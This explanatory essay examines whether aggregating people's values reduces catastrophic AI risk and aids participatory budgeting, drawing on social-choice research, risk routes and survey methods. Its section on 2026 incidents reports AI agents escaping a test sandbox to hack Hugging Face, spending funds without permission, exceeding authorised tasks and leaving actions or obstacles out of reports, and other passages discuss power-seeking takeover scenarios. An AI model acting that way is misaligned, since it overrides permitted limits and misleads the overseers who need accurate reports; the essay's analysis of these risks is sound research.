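# Combining People's Values to Reduce Catastrophic AI Risk and Support Participatory Decisions

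## What value aggregation is and what is claimed for it

Value aggregation combines many people's values into one statement or model that can guide a decision for all of them. For example, three residents of a city might disagree about whether it should encourage commuting by private car. One values personal freedom most and supports the idea. Another puts the environment first and opposes it. The third cares most about efficient transport and also opposes it, because the city's roads are too poor to carry every commuter. The city has to adopt one policy that will apply to all three.

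A vote settles the question two to one, but it records only which side each resident took. It doesn't show how much the car matters to the resident who lost, or that the two opponents have different reasons. Those reasons matter because the third resident would change her vote if the city improved its roads, even though her values would stay the same. Researchers who aggregate values want to work with the reasons behind the votes. This example is a version of one in Víctor Abia Alonso's (2025) master's thesis at City St George's, University of London, where his answer depended on the rule he used to combine the three residents' values.

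### The terms

In this literature, a value is a belief about what matters that lets a person judge actions as better or worse. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) represents a value in a form a computer can use, as two numbers between −1 and 1 for each action, one for doing it and one for not doing it. At the scene of a traffic accident, for example, helping scores +1 for benevolence and failing to help scores −1.

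A value system is a set of values together with how much each one matters to a person or group, so two people can share all their values and still have different value systems. Some researchers only rank the values (safety above freedom, for example). Abia Alonso instead gives each value a weight, with the weights adding up to one, because a ranking doesn't show how strongly a person feels. Researchers also disagree about whether everyone has to mean the same thing by a value. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) lets each person have their own interpretation of a value as well as their own weights. Abia Alonso assumes a value has one shared meaning in any given context, and treats opposite interpretations of "security", such as those in disagreements over guns, as two values with the same name.

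Value aggregation combines the value systems of several people into a single value system that should represent the group. Researchers call the result a consensus value system. The name is slightly misleading, since nobody has to agree to the system. A computer could calculate one from the three residents' answers without their ever meeting, and all three could reject it.

Value aggregation draws on social choice theory, an older field that studies how to combine individual preferences or judgements into collective ones. Its modern form dates from the economist Kenneth Arrow's work in the 1950s. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) recounts Arrow's proof that only dictatorship satisfies a short list of modest-looking conditions on combining rankings, so any other rule must violate at least one of them. Most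 of the theory concerns options that voters rank, such as candidates. Abia Alonso and his co-authors argue that combining values requires something more, because each value carries judgements about actions, and a group that adopts a ranking of values also commits itself to certain decisions.

Alignment means making an AI system act on the goals or values people intend for it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, splits the problem into a technical half (how to build values into a system so that it reliably acts on them) and a normative half (which values those should be). Value aggregation belongs to the normative half. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large and lasting harm, including human extinction and permanent loss of control over the future. Participatory politics means citizens taking part directly in public decisions, both during and between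 elections. Participatory budgeting, in which residents propose and choose projects to fund from a public budget, is one of its most widely used forms.

Much of the AI literature omits these definitions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% name no particular group whose values the AI should follow. They sampled papers that cite four well-known works on training AI with human feedback, which probably inflates the share that use preferences. Their annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values. The substitution of preferences for values still matters for what follows. In most of these papers, a preference is a person's choice between two answers. Gabriel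 points out that people prefer things that harm them, and that people who have had few opportunities learn to want less than they are due.

### The double claim and its premises

Abia Alonso claims that value aggregation would help settle which values an AI system should follow, and that it would help in participatory politics, where a model of citizens' values could guide how a city spends its money. He connects alignment to catastrophe in a single sentence, writing that the work matters especially to future generations given "the growing importance of AI alignment in mitigating the worst-case risks" of AI.

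He asserts this without testing it. The thesis consists of the commuting case, proofs about two ways of aggregating values, and a trial on European survey answers about divorce and same-sex parenting, which he calls a proof of concept. Nothing in it measures a catastrophic risk or models how aggregation would reduce it. That is not a serious fault in a thesis about the mathematics of aggregation, but someone else still has to make the argument. The follow-up paper with Serramia and Alonso does not make it either, and argues from participatory budgets instead.

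Spelled out, the argument about catastrophe seems to need five premises:

1. Powerful AI systems will act on some set of values.
2. If that set is narrow or wrong, the result could be a catastrophe.
3. A fair aggregate of many people's values is safer than the values such systems would otherwise act on.
4. Researchers can compute such an aggregate.
5. Developers can make AI systems follow it.

If all five hold, combining people's values well lowers the chance of catastrophe. If any one is false, this argument fails, though aggregation might still be worth having for other reasons.

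The way companies already train AI systems comes close to giving them a set of values to act on. A language model learns partly from people who compare two of its answers and pick the better one. When those people disagree, the training still has to produce one score per answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that under idealised conditions this training ranks answers exactly as a classical voting rule would. Developers therefore aggregate people's judgements even if they never think about doing so. Those judgements may come from only a few people. Smart and colleagues quote OpenAI researchers as writing that they had aligned an early instruction-following model to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

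A set of values can be dangerous because it is wrong, meaning that nobody holds it, or because it is narrow, meaning that only a few people do. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) illustrates wrong values with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns sand, water and finally human beings into them. Small versions of this have happened. Gabriel recalls an AI agent that learned to maximise its score in a racing game by circling forever and never finishing the race. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives an example of narrow values. The decision to deploy transformative AI will probably fall to a few political leaders and company heads whose public conduct suggests unusually little fear of existential risk, so humanity could end up taking a gamble that the average person would refuse. The evidence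 about those leaders' attitudes is impressionistic, but if it is right, consulting more people would plausibly change the decision. It is much less clear that consultation would prevent the paperclip outcome, since nobody wanted it in the first place.

Not everyone expects AI to cause a catastrophe. When *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk, one respondent named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans, and another named people's readiness to rule catastrophe out. Smart and colleagues call it a "contested belief" that alignment with human values would prevent such outcomes.

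The case for aggregation depends mostly on the claim that a fair aggregate is safer. Conitzer and colleagues give the fullest case for principled aggregation. They expect it to produce a fairer system, more accurate feedback on factual questions (because a varied group is less likely to miss something important) and wider acceptance. They also warn that ad hoc methods could marginalise large groups and "create a basis for conflict" between groups of people, or between the AI systems that represent them. These are expectations set out in a position paper, and only the point about conflict bears directly on large-scale harm. Fairness and safety are different properties, so someone has to show that a fairer system is also safer.

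Some researchers think that avoiding catastrophe does not require an aggregate. Smart and colleagues also quote a 2023 paper on controlling superhuman models, which assumes that researchers can avoid the worst outcomes without first solving the philosophy of human values or of value aggregation. Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist conception of alignment, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist one, which seeks the best scheme for a whole society or the world. If the minimalist conception is enough to prevent catastrophe, a careful aggregate mostly improves life afterward. But if a poor choice of values can itself cause a catastrophe, for instance through domination or war, the aggregate also matters for preventing one.

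Gabriel discusses two other candidates for a fair procedure alongside aggregation: principles that people with different outlooks already endorse, such as human rights, and principles that people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. An older proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Abia Alonso's version of value aggregation takes people's current values as fixed.

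Researchers can so far compute several different aggregates of people's values, under certain assumptions. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, developed what most of this literature treats as the first method. In March 2026, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues still knew of no other group that had tackled the problem before them, although *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) lists one more attempt, which borrows a technique from decision analysis. Abia Alonso's version assumes that a finite list of values covers the context and that weights capture how people rank them. Gabriel doubts that individual preferences are a sound basis for aggregation, because they are often inconsistent and change with how someone describes the choice.

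A good aggregate of people's values does not solve the technical half of alignment, which is making an AI system follow that aggregate. Halpern and colleagues note that developers can learn a scoring model with every desirable property of fair aggregation, then train a system against its scores and still get one without those properties. Arvan, whom Smart and colleagues cite, objects more broadly that nobody can reliably align such a system, because any finite record of good behaviour fits countless ways of behaving badly later. If he is right, his argument counts against every alignment method, whether or not it uses an aggregate.

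The argument for using aggregated values in public decisions is similar, but the stakes are lower. Any city budget favours some values over others, whoever draws it up. In participatory budgeting, the residents who vote decide, but few vote. In Paris in 2023, about 6.5% of residents did. Everyone else also pays for the projects and lives with them. Abia Alonso and his co-authors hold that low turnout tilts results towards wealthier citizens, though they admit in a longer version of the paper, *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025), that more studies of who takes part are needed. A value system representing all residents would show officials what non-voters care about, and they could weigh this alongside the votes. This too requires that somebody can compute the aggregate and that the city can act on it.

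Both arguments therefore rely on the same middle step, but success in one carries over only partly to the other. A city allocates money by an explicit calculation, so officials can enter the combined values directly, without a training process. A city can also correct a bad budget the following year. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on the duty of states to regulate AI, warns that with advanced AI there may be only one chance to get it right.

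### The three stages of value inference

Researchers use the term "value inference" for deriving a group's value system from what its members do and say. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) divided it into three stages in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, and later authors have mostly kept this division.

Value identification means finding the values relevant to a given decision. Transparency, for example, matters in government, but privacy matters more for medical records. Psychologists and ethicists have drawn up general lists of human values, but Liscio and colleagues consider these too generic for practical use and object that experts compiled them without involving the people concerned.

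Estimation means working out how much each of those values matters to each person. Asking people directly often gives incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match what they do. Inferring values from behaviour is also difficult because, as *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) points out, a single behaviour may reflect several values at once. The resident who opposes the car might care about clean air or about traffic jams, and an observer cannot tell which until she explains why. Liscio and colleagues therefore want to combine people's choices with the reasons they give for them.

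Aggregation combines the individual value systems into one for the group. The same authors warn about their own framework that when people fall into distinct clusters, a single consensus may represent no one, and several might serve better. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues built their method to produce several consensuses.

Mistakes at one stage show up at another. Liscio and colleagues imagine a government consulting the public on COVID-19 rules, where the value system that software estimates for a participant named Amber differs noticeably from the one it computes for society. The list of values may have left out something she cares about, or the software may have misread her behaviour. She may also dispute that she differs from society at all, in which case the aggregation needs to be rechecked. Liscio and colleagues want Amber to go through these possibilities with an AI assistant rather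 than have corrections made automatically.

The three stages don't cover everything that combining values requires. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they omit value learning, which means working out how well a given decision serves a given value. For the argument about catastrophe, someone must first identify which catastrophes a better set of values could avert. Someone must also decide who has standing, meaning whose values are aggregated, before elicitation, which means finding out what those people value. The result may still permit something terrible, which is why Gabriel describes rights as claims that individuals hold against the group. Participants may also lie, and Liscio and colleagues observe that when the rule protects whoever is furthest from the consensus, one false report can shift the outcome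 significantly. A developer can train a system on the combined values, or a city can use them to guide its spending, only after these issues have been addressed.

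## Deciding which catastrophic risks combined values can reduce

A better set of combined values would reduce some catastrophic AI risks far more than others. AI could cause a catastrophe in at least five ways. A system might fail to follow the values its developers gave it. Someone might use a working system to do deliberate harm. A small group might use obedient systems to seize power or make its own values permanent. Rival groups might race each other or go to war. People might also lose influence gradually, without any single event that looks like a takeover. These risks overlap. For example, a company in a race may release a system it can't control.

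### Which values, and whether a system follows them

Gabriel's split between the normative and technical halves of alignment helps sort the routes. He thinks the way engineers build a system may limit the values they can put into it. He therefore doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can finish the technical half first and load whatever values society chooses later.

Gabriel discusses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. This approach closely resembles act utilitarianism, the moral theory that people should do whatever produces the most happiness overall. A right, by contrast, forbids certain acts however much good they would do. Gabriel notes that perhaps the most promising way to add such limits requires engineers to specify them completely in advance, and that systems then tend to respect them only approximately.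 If a group's consensus value system included a right to privacy, reinforcement learning might produce a system that weighs that right against the benefits of violating it.

Technical choices also depend on normative ones. Gabriel argues that researchers who hope to avoid choosing values by letting AI learn them from human behaviour would still have to decide whose behaviour it should learn from, and whether to leave out sociopaths and fundamentalists. People also make mistakes, so what they do can't establish what they ought to do.

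So nobody can fully separate the two halves in advance, but for any particular failure we can still ask whether the developers chose the wrong values or the system failed to follow the right ones. One test for each route to catastrophe is to imagine that developers already had the best possible consensus value system, and ask whether the catastrophe could still happen.

### The five routes

An AI system that doesn't follow the values it is given could still cause a catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the common fear that a wrongly designed artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks) would resist human control and seek power, ending in permanent human disempowerment or extinction. The usual reason for expecting this is that power, resources and survival help with almost any goal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk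 of an AI Race* (2026) repeats this argument, but also quotes a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that it doesn't exist.

A better aggregate would help a little here. When a system faithfully pursues a target that its developers wrote down badly, consulting more people might reveal what the developers left out. It would make no difference if the system were pursuing something else altogether. Gabriel also warns that pursuing a target to the limit could be disastrous even when the target is almost right. A finite list of weighted values can hardly be better than that, and no one can ask the public about every situation in advance. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that the growing autonomy of AI was one of the main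 reasons researchers worry about alignment, partly because people can't foresee all the situations an autonomous system will meet.

Deliberate misuse is partly a question of values. If someone asks for help with a biological weapon, an AI system that only follows its user's intentions would help, while one that acts on the values of the wider population would refuse. But developers don't need a new way of combining values to learn that people oppose biological weapons. The difficulty is making models refuse reliably. When OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models in November 2026, it reported that they had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules, and that it had adjusted their refusals in response (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Combined values would be more useful for contested decisions, such as how much to help someone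 who says they are testing a network's security. They would not stop someone who has their own copy of a model and can retrain it.

Aggregation is much better suited to the risk that a small group controls obedient AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, defines power centralisation as a concentration of power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful AI. Here the system does what its operators intend, and their intentions cause the harm. Even well-meaning operators could cause such harm. Gabriel thinks that trying to build the one true morality into powerful technology could lead to domination, because other people would have reasonable grounds to reject it. A system that acted on a broad aggregate of people's values would refuse to help with a coup and would not entrench its makers'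 outlook.

However, the people in charge would have to adopt the combined values, and those who most want power have the least reason to do so. Someone with authority over them would have to require it. Combining many people's values also doesn't prevent a whole society from making its mistakes permanent. Gabriel points out that people in the past accepted serious injustices as normal, and he advises against tying AI too closely to present morality.

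Races are harder to influence through values, because the rivals may already want the same things. *Against racing to AGI* gives an example in which a developer that races while its rival holds back gets 4 units of benefit and the rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. A developer that expects its rival to race therefore does better by racing too, even if both would endorse the same consensus value system. That system would change this only if it made the rivals care more about each other's losses, or if it came with a way for each to check that the other had stopped. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that slowing the race could plausibly reduce both the chance of an AI takeover and the chance of catastrophic misuse.

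Conflict over morality is different because an aggregate of values that both sides accepted could give them shared terms. Gabriel cites the psychologist Joshua Greene's observation that decent people often fight because they hold different common-sense views about what is right. Shared terms are the benefit Conitzer and colleagues hoped for when they warned about conflict, but they would not remove every clash between the AI systems that represent people. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) argues that each AI agent has to fit its assigned task, fundamental human values and its own user's understanding of those values, and that interactions among agents can amplify misalignment. Two agents could share fundamental values and still compete in damaging ways on behalf of users with opposed interests.

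People could gradually lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that those who do not prioritise gaining power are likely to lose influence to those who do. For instance, a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions might lose business to one that hands them to faster AI systems. A good aggregate could record that people want to remain in charge, and Gabriel tentatively suggests that people who didn't know their own place in society would ask for opportunities for human control. But a company that acted on this wish could still lose to one that ignored it. People might also come to care less about remaining in charge, since McKinlay and colleagues note that autonomous agents may shape how human values develop. An aggregate taken twenty years from now would partly reflect AI's influence on what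 people want.

### The argument from refused orders

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, has proposed a way that combining values could prevent a disaster. In *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, Joe Edelman and Oliver Klingefjord argue that the danger comes from models aligned only with "operator intent", meaning they do whatever the person or organisation running them wants.

The first of the argument's two parts concerns arms races. Marketers already use language models to compete for attention, and they can retrain those models on whatever works best against their competitors. Political parties can do the same. Edelman and Klingefjord expect a Republican model that enrages Republicans and wears down Democrats, and a Democratic model that enrages Democrats and wears down Republicans. They also expect similar contests in which models invent stories or manipulate markets.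 Everyone would end up worse off from these contests, even though each model served its operator well.

The second part concerns people in the chains of command of armies, governments and financial firms who refuse harmful orders. Edelman and Klingefjord mention military personnel who refused to launch nuclear weapons and hedge fund managers who turned down dishonest ways to make money. They expect organisations to replace such people with AI systems that are loyal, knowledgeable and cheaper. They call these systems "artificial sociopaths", and believe it is "game over" if the chains of command fill up with them. One person could then carry out an order that once needed the cooperation of hundreds.

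This is a good argument against making obedience the only goal of alignment. It covers misuse, seizures of power and races together, and it explains how success on the technical half of alignment could make things worse. According to a footnote, alignment researchers who achieve the usual goal of following the operator's intent will have created artificial sociopaths.

Aggregating people's values needs a further argument, because a developer could simply write a list of orders that its model must refuse. Edelman and Klingefjord acknowledge that current models refuse most blatantly harmful requests, but they argue that this can't last. In their view, millions of people won't accept a model that overrules them on the judgement of a small team at a company, so a model that disobeys needs values that the public helped to choose. Edelman and Klingefjord propose collecting these values in a moral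 graph, a map of which values participants consider wiser in which situations. Their argument is plausible for difficult cases, such as an order that is legal but cruel, but less convincing for a nuclear launch or a coup, where a refusal would protect people whether or not the public had helped to write the rule.

Edelman and Klingefjord admit that users prefer models that always obey, so a general who wants a loyal system has every reason to choose a model without public values. If only one company's model has those values, he can use a competitor's, unless governments restrict those models too. Edelman and Klingefjord also say that their method should not decide win-lose disputes over hard power. They designed it to detect such disputes and leave them to some other mechanism. A struggle over who controls powerful AI is likely to be one of these disputes.

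### Reliability first

Critics can reply that a system has to follow instructions reliably before it matters whose instructions they are. If developers can't get an agent to stay inside a test environment, they are unlikely to get it to respect a subtle compromise among millions of people's values. A related position is that developers should solve the alignment problem before building powerful systems. *Against racing to AGI* describes this position as popular, especially among leading AI companies.

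The reply is correct that reliability is necessary, but that doesn't mean the choice of values can wait. If a company makes its AI perfectly obedient first, it will for a time have the system that Edelman and Klingefjord fear, and it may not choose to give up that control later. *Misalignment or misuse?* examines a trade-off in which efforts to prevent an AI takeover may make AI more useful to people who would misuse it. *Against racing to AGI* discusses the view that progress in alignment research depends mostly on progress in the most advanced AI. If that view is right, developers also can't finish the technical work before they build systems that somebody could misuse.

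### The incidents of 2026

During 2026, several AI companies found that their agents had broken rules that hardly anyone disputes. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software weaknesses when agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's investigators said the agent appeared to be looking for the test answers instead of solving the task, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats the breach partly as misalignment in training and evaluation, and discusses difficult tasks "without a safe exit".

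Other cases involved less damage but equally simple rules. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a research agent that spent test funds without permission and then left the spending out of its report. In October OpenAI disclosed four incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical", but *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had taken months to discover or disclose them. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

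California sued OpenAI in November. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested the allegations, and IBTimes UK points out that the figure is not a count of successful attacks. OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta have both said their own systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

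The behaviour of recent models provides the clearest evidence about values and obedience. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. The UK's AI Security Institute had found similar behaviour in simulations with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on simulated targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly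 forbidden. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

These incidents support the reply that reliability comes first. Almost any fair way of combining values would keep the rules against breaking into other people's computers, spending money without permission and hiding it afterwards. Developers already held these values, but their systems did not act on them. OpenAI's response was also technical. It cut off internet access while training its most advanced models, citing "the current state of alignment research" among its reasons, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It later gave four outside organisations access to its internal models, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one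 of these organisations will assess whether the models could covertly work against their developers' intentions.

The problem persisted in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. According to OpenAI's documentation, which thezvi quotes, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

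The incidents also complicate Edelman and Klingefjord's case for models that sometimes disobey, because an agent that exceeds its instructions when it judges an action harmless is using its own discretion badly. But the people they admire all refused to do something, rather than taking drastic action without permission. A developer could let a model refuse orders on moral grounds while forbidding it to do anything its user hasn't authorised. Such a model would fit their argument without excusing what happened in 2026.

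The public's values might have helped with one question, how often an agent should stop and ask. The answer depends partly on values, and people could reasonably disagree about it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 had become better at finishing tasks without giving up but worse at staying within limits. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that balancing the two is difficult. This looks like the problem Gabriel describes, in which training rewards results and handles prohibitions poorly, although OpenAI had yet to establish the cause.

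The incidents are much weaker evidence about the size of the other risks. Companies found most of them by testing their systems or reviewing what their agents had done. An obedient system that helps its owner gain power would break none of its owner's rules, so this kind of review would not flag it. Commercial events in 2026 also fit the first half of the Meaning Alignment Institute's argument fairly well. OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and resume, and Bloomberg describes it as in a "heated battle" with Anthropic for business customers. That competitive pressure would exist even if both companies trained their models on the same excellent values.

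### A worked example

How much aggregation could reduce the total risk depends on how that risk divides between these causes. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, with 7 percentage points from systems that ignore their values and 3 from narrow control, meaning a small group using obedient systems for its own ends. Each possible catastrophe is counted under only one cause, so the points add up. If a better aggregate halves the risk from narrow control, the total falls to 7 + 1.5 = 8.5%.

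If the catastrophe were human extinction, a reduction of 1.5 points would be a large benefit. But halving the first part would reduce the risk by 3.5 points, and an aggregate that eliminated narrow control would still leave a 7% risk. If work on aggregation delayed technical research enough to add 1.5 points to the first part, it would cancel the gain.

Halving may also be too optimistic. Suppose adopting the aggregate always prevents a catastrophe from narrow control, but the people in charge adopt it in only one out of five such cases. The total risk then falls by 0.6 percentage points, to 9.4%.

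Successful technical research would change this division. For example, it might cut the first part from 7 points to 2 but raise the second part, the risk from narrow control, from 3 to 5, because a small group could now depend on its systems. The total would fall from 10% to 7%, so the research would be well worth doing. Halving the risk from narrow control would then remove 2.5 points instead of 1.5. In this example, combining values becomes more useful as AI systems become more reliable, so a society that waited for reliable systems before starting this work would have no aggregate ready when it would be most useful.

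## Choosing whose values count and collecting them

Before combining people's values, someone has to decide whose values count. For a city budget, the obvious group is residents, including children, who will live with the decisions for longer than the adults who vote on them, but commuters also use the city's roads. An AI company could consult its users, the citizens of one country, or everyone alive. Consulting only users is a poor choice if the aim is to stop AI from serving a narrow group, because a catastrophe would also harm people who have never used a chatbot.

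Future people may have more at stake than anyone else, but we can't ask them what they value, and decisions made now will partly shape their values. A designer could guess at those values or count the concern that living people feel for their descendants. The second approach gives future people only as much weight as living people choose to give them.

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) gives standing to "moral subjects", individuals who hold ethical values, and notes that researchers disagree about which animals or AI systems qualify. The paper also distinguishes a being's values from its interests, meaning what is good for it. A hen has an interest in not suffering even if she has no ethical views. A designer who wants to protect hens may therefore do better to write a rule about their interests than to try to work out their values.

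Designers could also exclude some people because of their views. Baum points out that an aggregate of society's values includes even a wish to torture puppies if any member of society has it. Excluding that person might be right, but the decision would rely on a moral judgement that doesn't come from the aggregate.

### The circularity problem

Baum argues more generally that whoever designs a system for combining values has to decide who has standing, how to measure what each person values, and how to combine the results. They can't base these decisions on society's aggregate values, because there is no aggregate until someone has made all three.

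Suppose a city has 100,000 residents and 50,000 commuters, and must decide whether commuters should have a say in its budget. Of the residents, 60,000 oppose the idea, and everyone else supports it. If only residents vote, the idea fails by 60,000 to 40,000, but if commuters vote too, it passes by 90,000 to 60,000. In both cases the result supports the choice of who could vote, and holding another vote to make that choice would have the same problem.

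Data from the European Values Study, a long-running survey of attitudes across Europe, show how much standing can matter. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues treat each of the 36 countries in its 2017 wave as one participant. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) uses 34 countries and calculates the consensus twice, once with every country counting equally and once with countries weighted by population. It covers two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and how good or bad divorce and adoption by same-sex couples are under each value, on a scale from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). The results below come from the rule that minimises the total distance between the consensus and the countries.

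| | Each country counts once | Weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on religiosity | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| Weight on permissiveness | 0.496 | 0.556 |
| Adoption, judged by religiosity | −0.288 | 0.007 |
| Adoption, judged by permissiveness | −0.054 | 0.187 |
| Divorce, judged by religiosity | 0.013 | 0.123 |
| Divorce, judged by permissiveness | 0.318 | 0.503 |

When each country counts once, religiosity comes out slightly ahead and both values count against adoption. When people are counted instead of countries, permissiveness leads and the objection to adoption disappears. Religiosity's lead in the first column is effectively a tie, since 17 countries put each value first. The change on adoption is more substantial. Europeans' views are the same in both columns, and only the method of counting differs.

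A designer who wants to treat participants equally first has to decide whether the participants are countries or people. In his thesis, Abia Alonso (2025) requires that a method give no participant extra influence because of who they are. A method that counts each country once meets this requirement if the participants are countries, but it gives one Icelander as much influence as more than 200 Germans.

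Lera-Leri and colleagues hope to develop a version in which each participant chooses an ethical principle for the aggregation as well as contributing their values. This would give people more control, but the designer would still have to decide who gets to choose and how to combine their choices.

Some choices are better than others despite the circularity. When a decision affects individuals, there are strong reasons to count people rather than countries. Designers can also run the calculation under several defensible choices and see which conclusions hold under all of them. In the European data, neither value counts against divorce under either weighting, so that conclusion is more reliable than any about adoption.

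But the problem weakens the claim that an aggregate would protect the world from a narrow set of values. A company that decides by itself who has standing, how to question them and how to combine their answers can build its own outlook into the aggregate, even without meaning to.

### Surveys

Surveys are the easiest way to reach a large population, and repeated surveys show how its values change. The European Values Study began in 1981 with interviews in ten countries (*About EVS*) and now covers nearly all of Europe. *Major new project to investigate how values are shifting across Europe* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, announced funding for the UK part of the next wave.

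However, researchers who use an existing survey have to work with the questions someone else chose. One of the original aims of the European survey was to find out whether Christian values still permeated European life, so it is a good source on religion. Lera-Leri and colleagues based the weights of both values on a single question about how important religion is in people's lives. A country's weight on religiosity is the share of its people who call religion important, and its weight on permissiveness is the remainder. In this model, a non-religious person who disapproves of divorce still adds to the weight on permissiveness.

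A second problem is that the survey asks only about doing each action, while the model also needs a judgement about not doing it. The authors assumed that the two are exact opposites, so if adoption scores 0.3, not adopting scores −0.3. This implies that a couple who choose not to adopt have done something wrong, which most people probably don't believe. The exercise is meant only to illustrate the method, and a survey designed for the purpose could avoid both problems. It would still record what people say about general questions, which may differ from what they would say about a particular decision.

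### Choices with stated reasons

Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, studied people's values in the context of a particular decision, using data from a 2020 consultation on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. Each of 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, such as having the municipality take the lead, leaving energy to the market, or turning the area into a national storage hub. Participants could then explain in writing why they gave points to a policy. Four annotators read the 3,229 explanations and marked the values in them. The researchers worked with the five most common values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

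The simplest way to estimate someone's values is from only the points they gave to policies. The researchers made a table of which values are relevant to which policies, and counted a value as relevant to a policy if at least 20 explanations for that policy mentioned it. A participant's score for a value is the total number of points they gave to the policies it is relevant to.

This method has an obvious flaw. It ranked cost-effectiveness first or joint first for every participant, however they divided their points, because cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies and so always scored 100.

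The researchers therefore tried giving people's explanations priority over their choices. They followed the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. If a value influenced a choice, it should appear in the explanation. When a participant's explanation for a policy mentions one value, but other values rank higher based on their points, the method stops counting those other values as relevant to that policy for that participant.

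For example, suppose someone gives 60 points to the storage hub and 40 to municipal leadership, and explains only the first choice, by saying residents should work together. The initial table lists cost-effectiveness, nature and self-determination as relevant to storage, but not cooperation. All five values are relevant to municipal leadership. Based on the points alone, cost-effectiveness, nature and self-determination each score 100, and cooperation and leadership each score only 40.

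The explanation conflicts with this ranking, so the method removes the three higher values from storage. Each falls to 40, which leaves all five values tied. The method then breaks the tie in favour of the value the person mentioned, so cooperation moves from joint last to first. This looks sensible if her sentence gave her main reason, but if she mentioned cooperation because it seemed more public-spirited than saving money, the method has replaced a rough estimate of her values with a wrong one.

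To test the methods, the researchers asked two evaluators to read participants' choices and explanations and judge which of two values mattered more to each person. When the evaluators agreed, the full method matched their answer 2.64 times as often as the method that used points alone. A method that ignored the points and counted the values people mentioned did almost as well, so most of the improvement seems to come from reading the explanations.

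The test is rather weak. The evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons that both of them answered, or 45%. If two informed readers can't agree on what someone values, it is hard to know what a computer's estimate should match. Nobody asked the participants whether the estimates were right, though Liscio and colleagues say asking them would be the most effective check.

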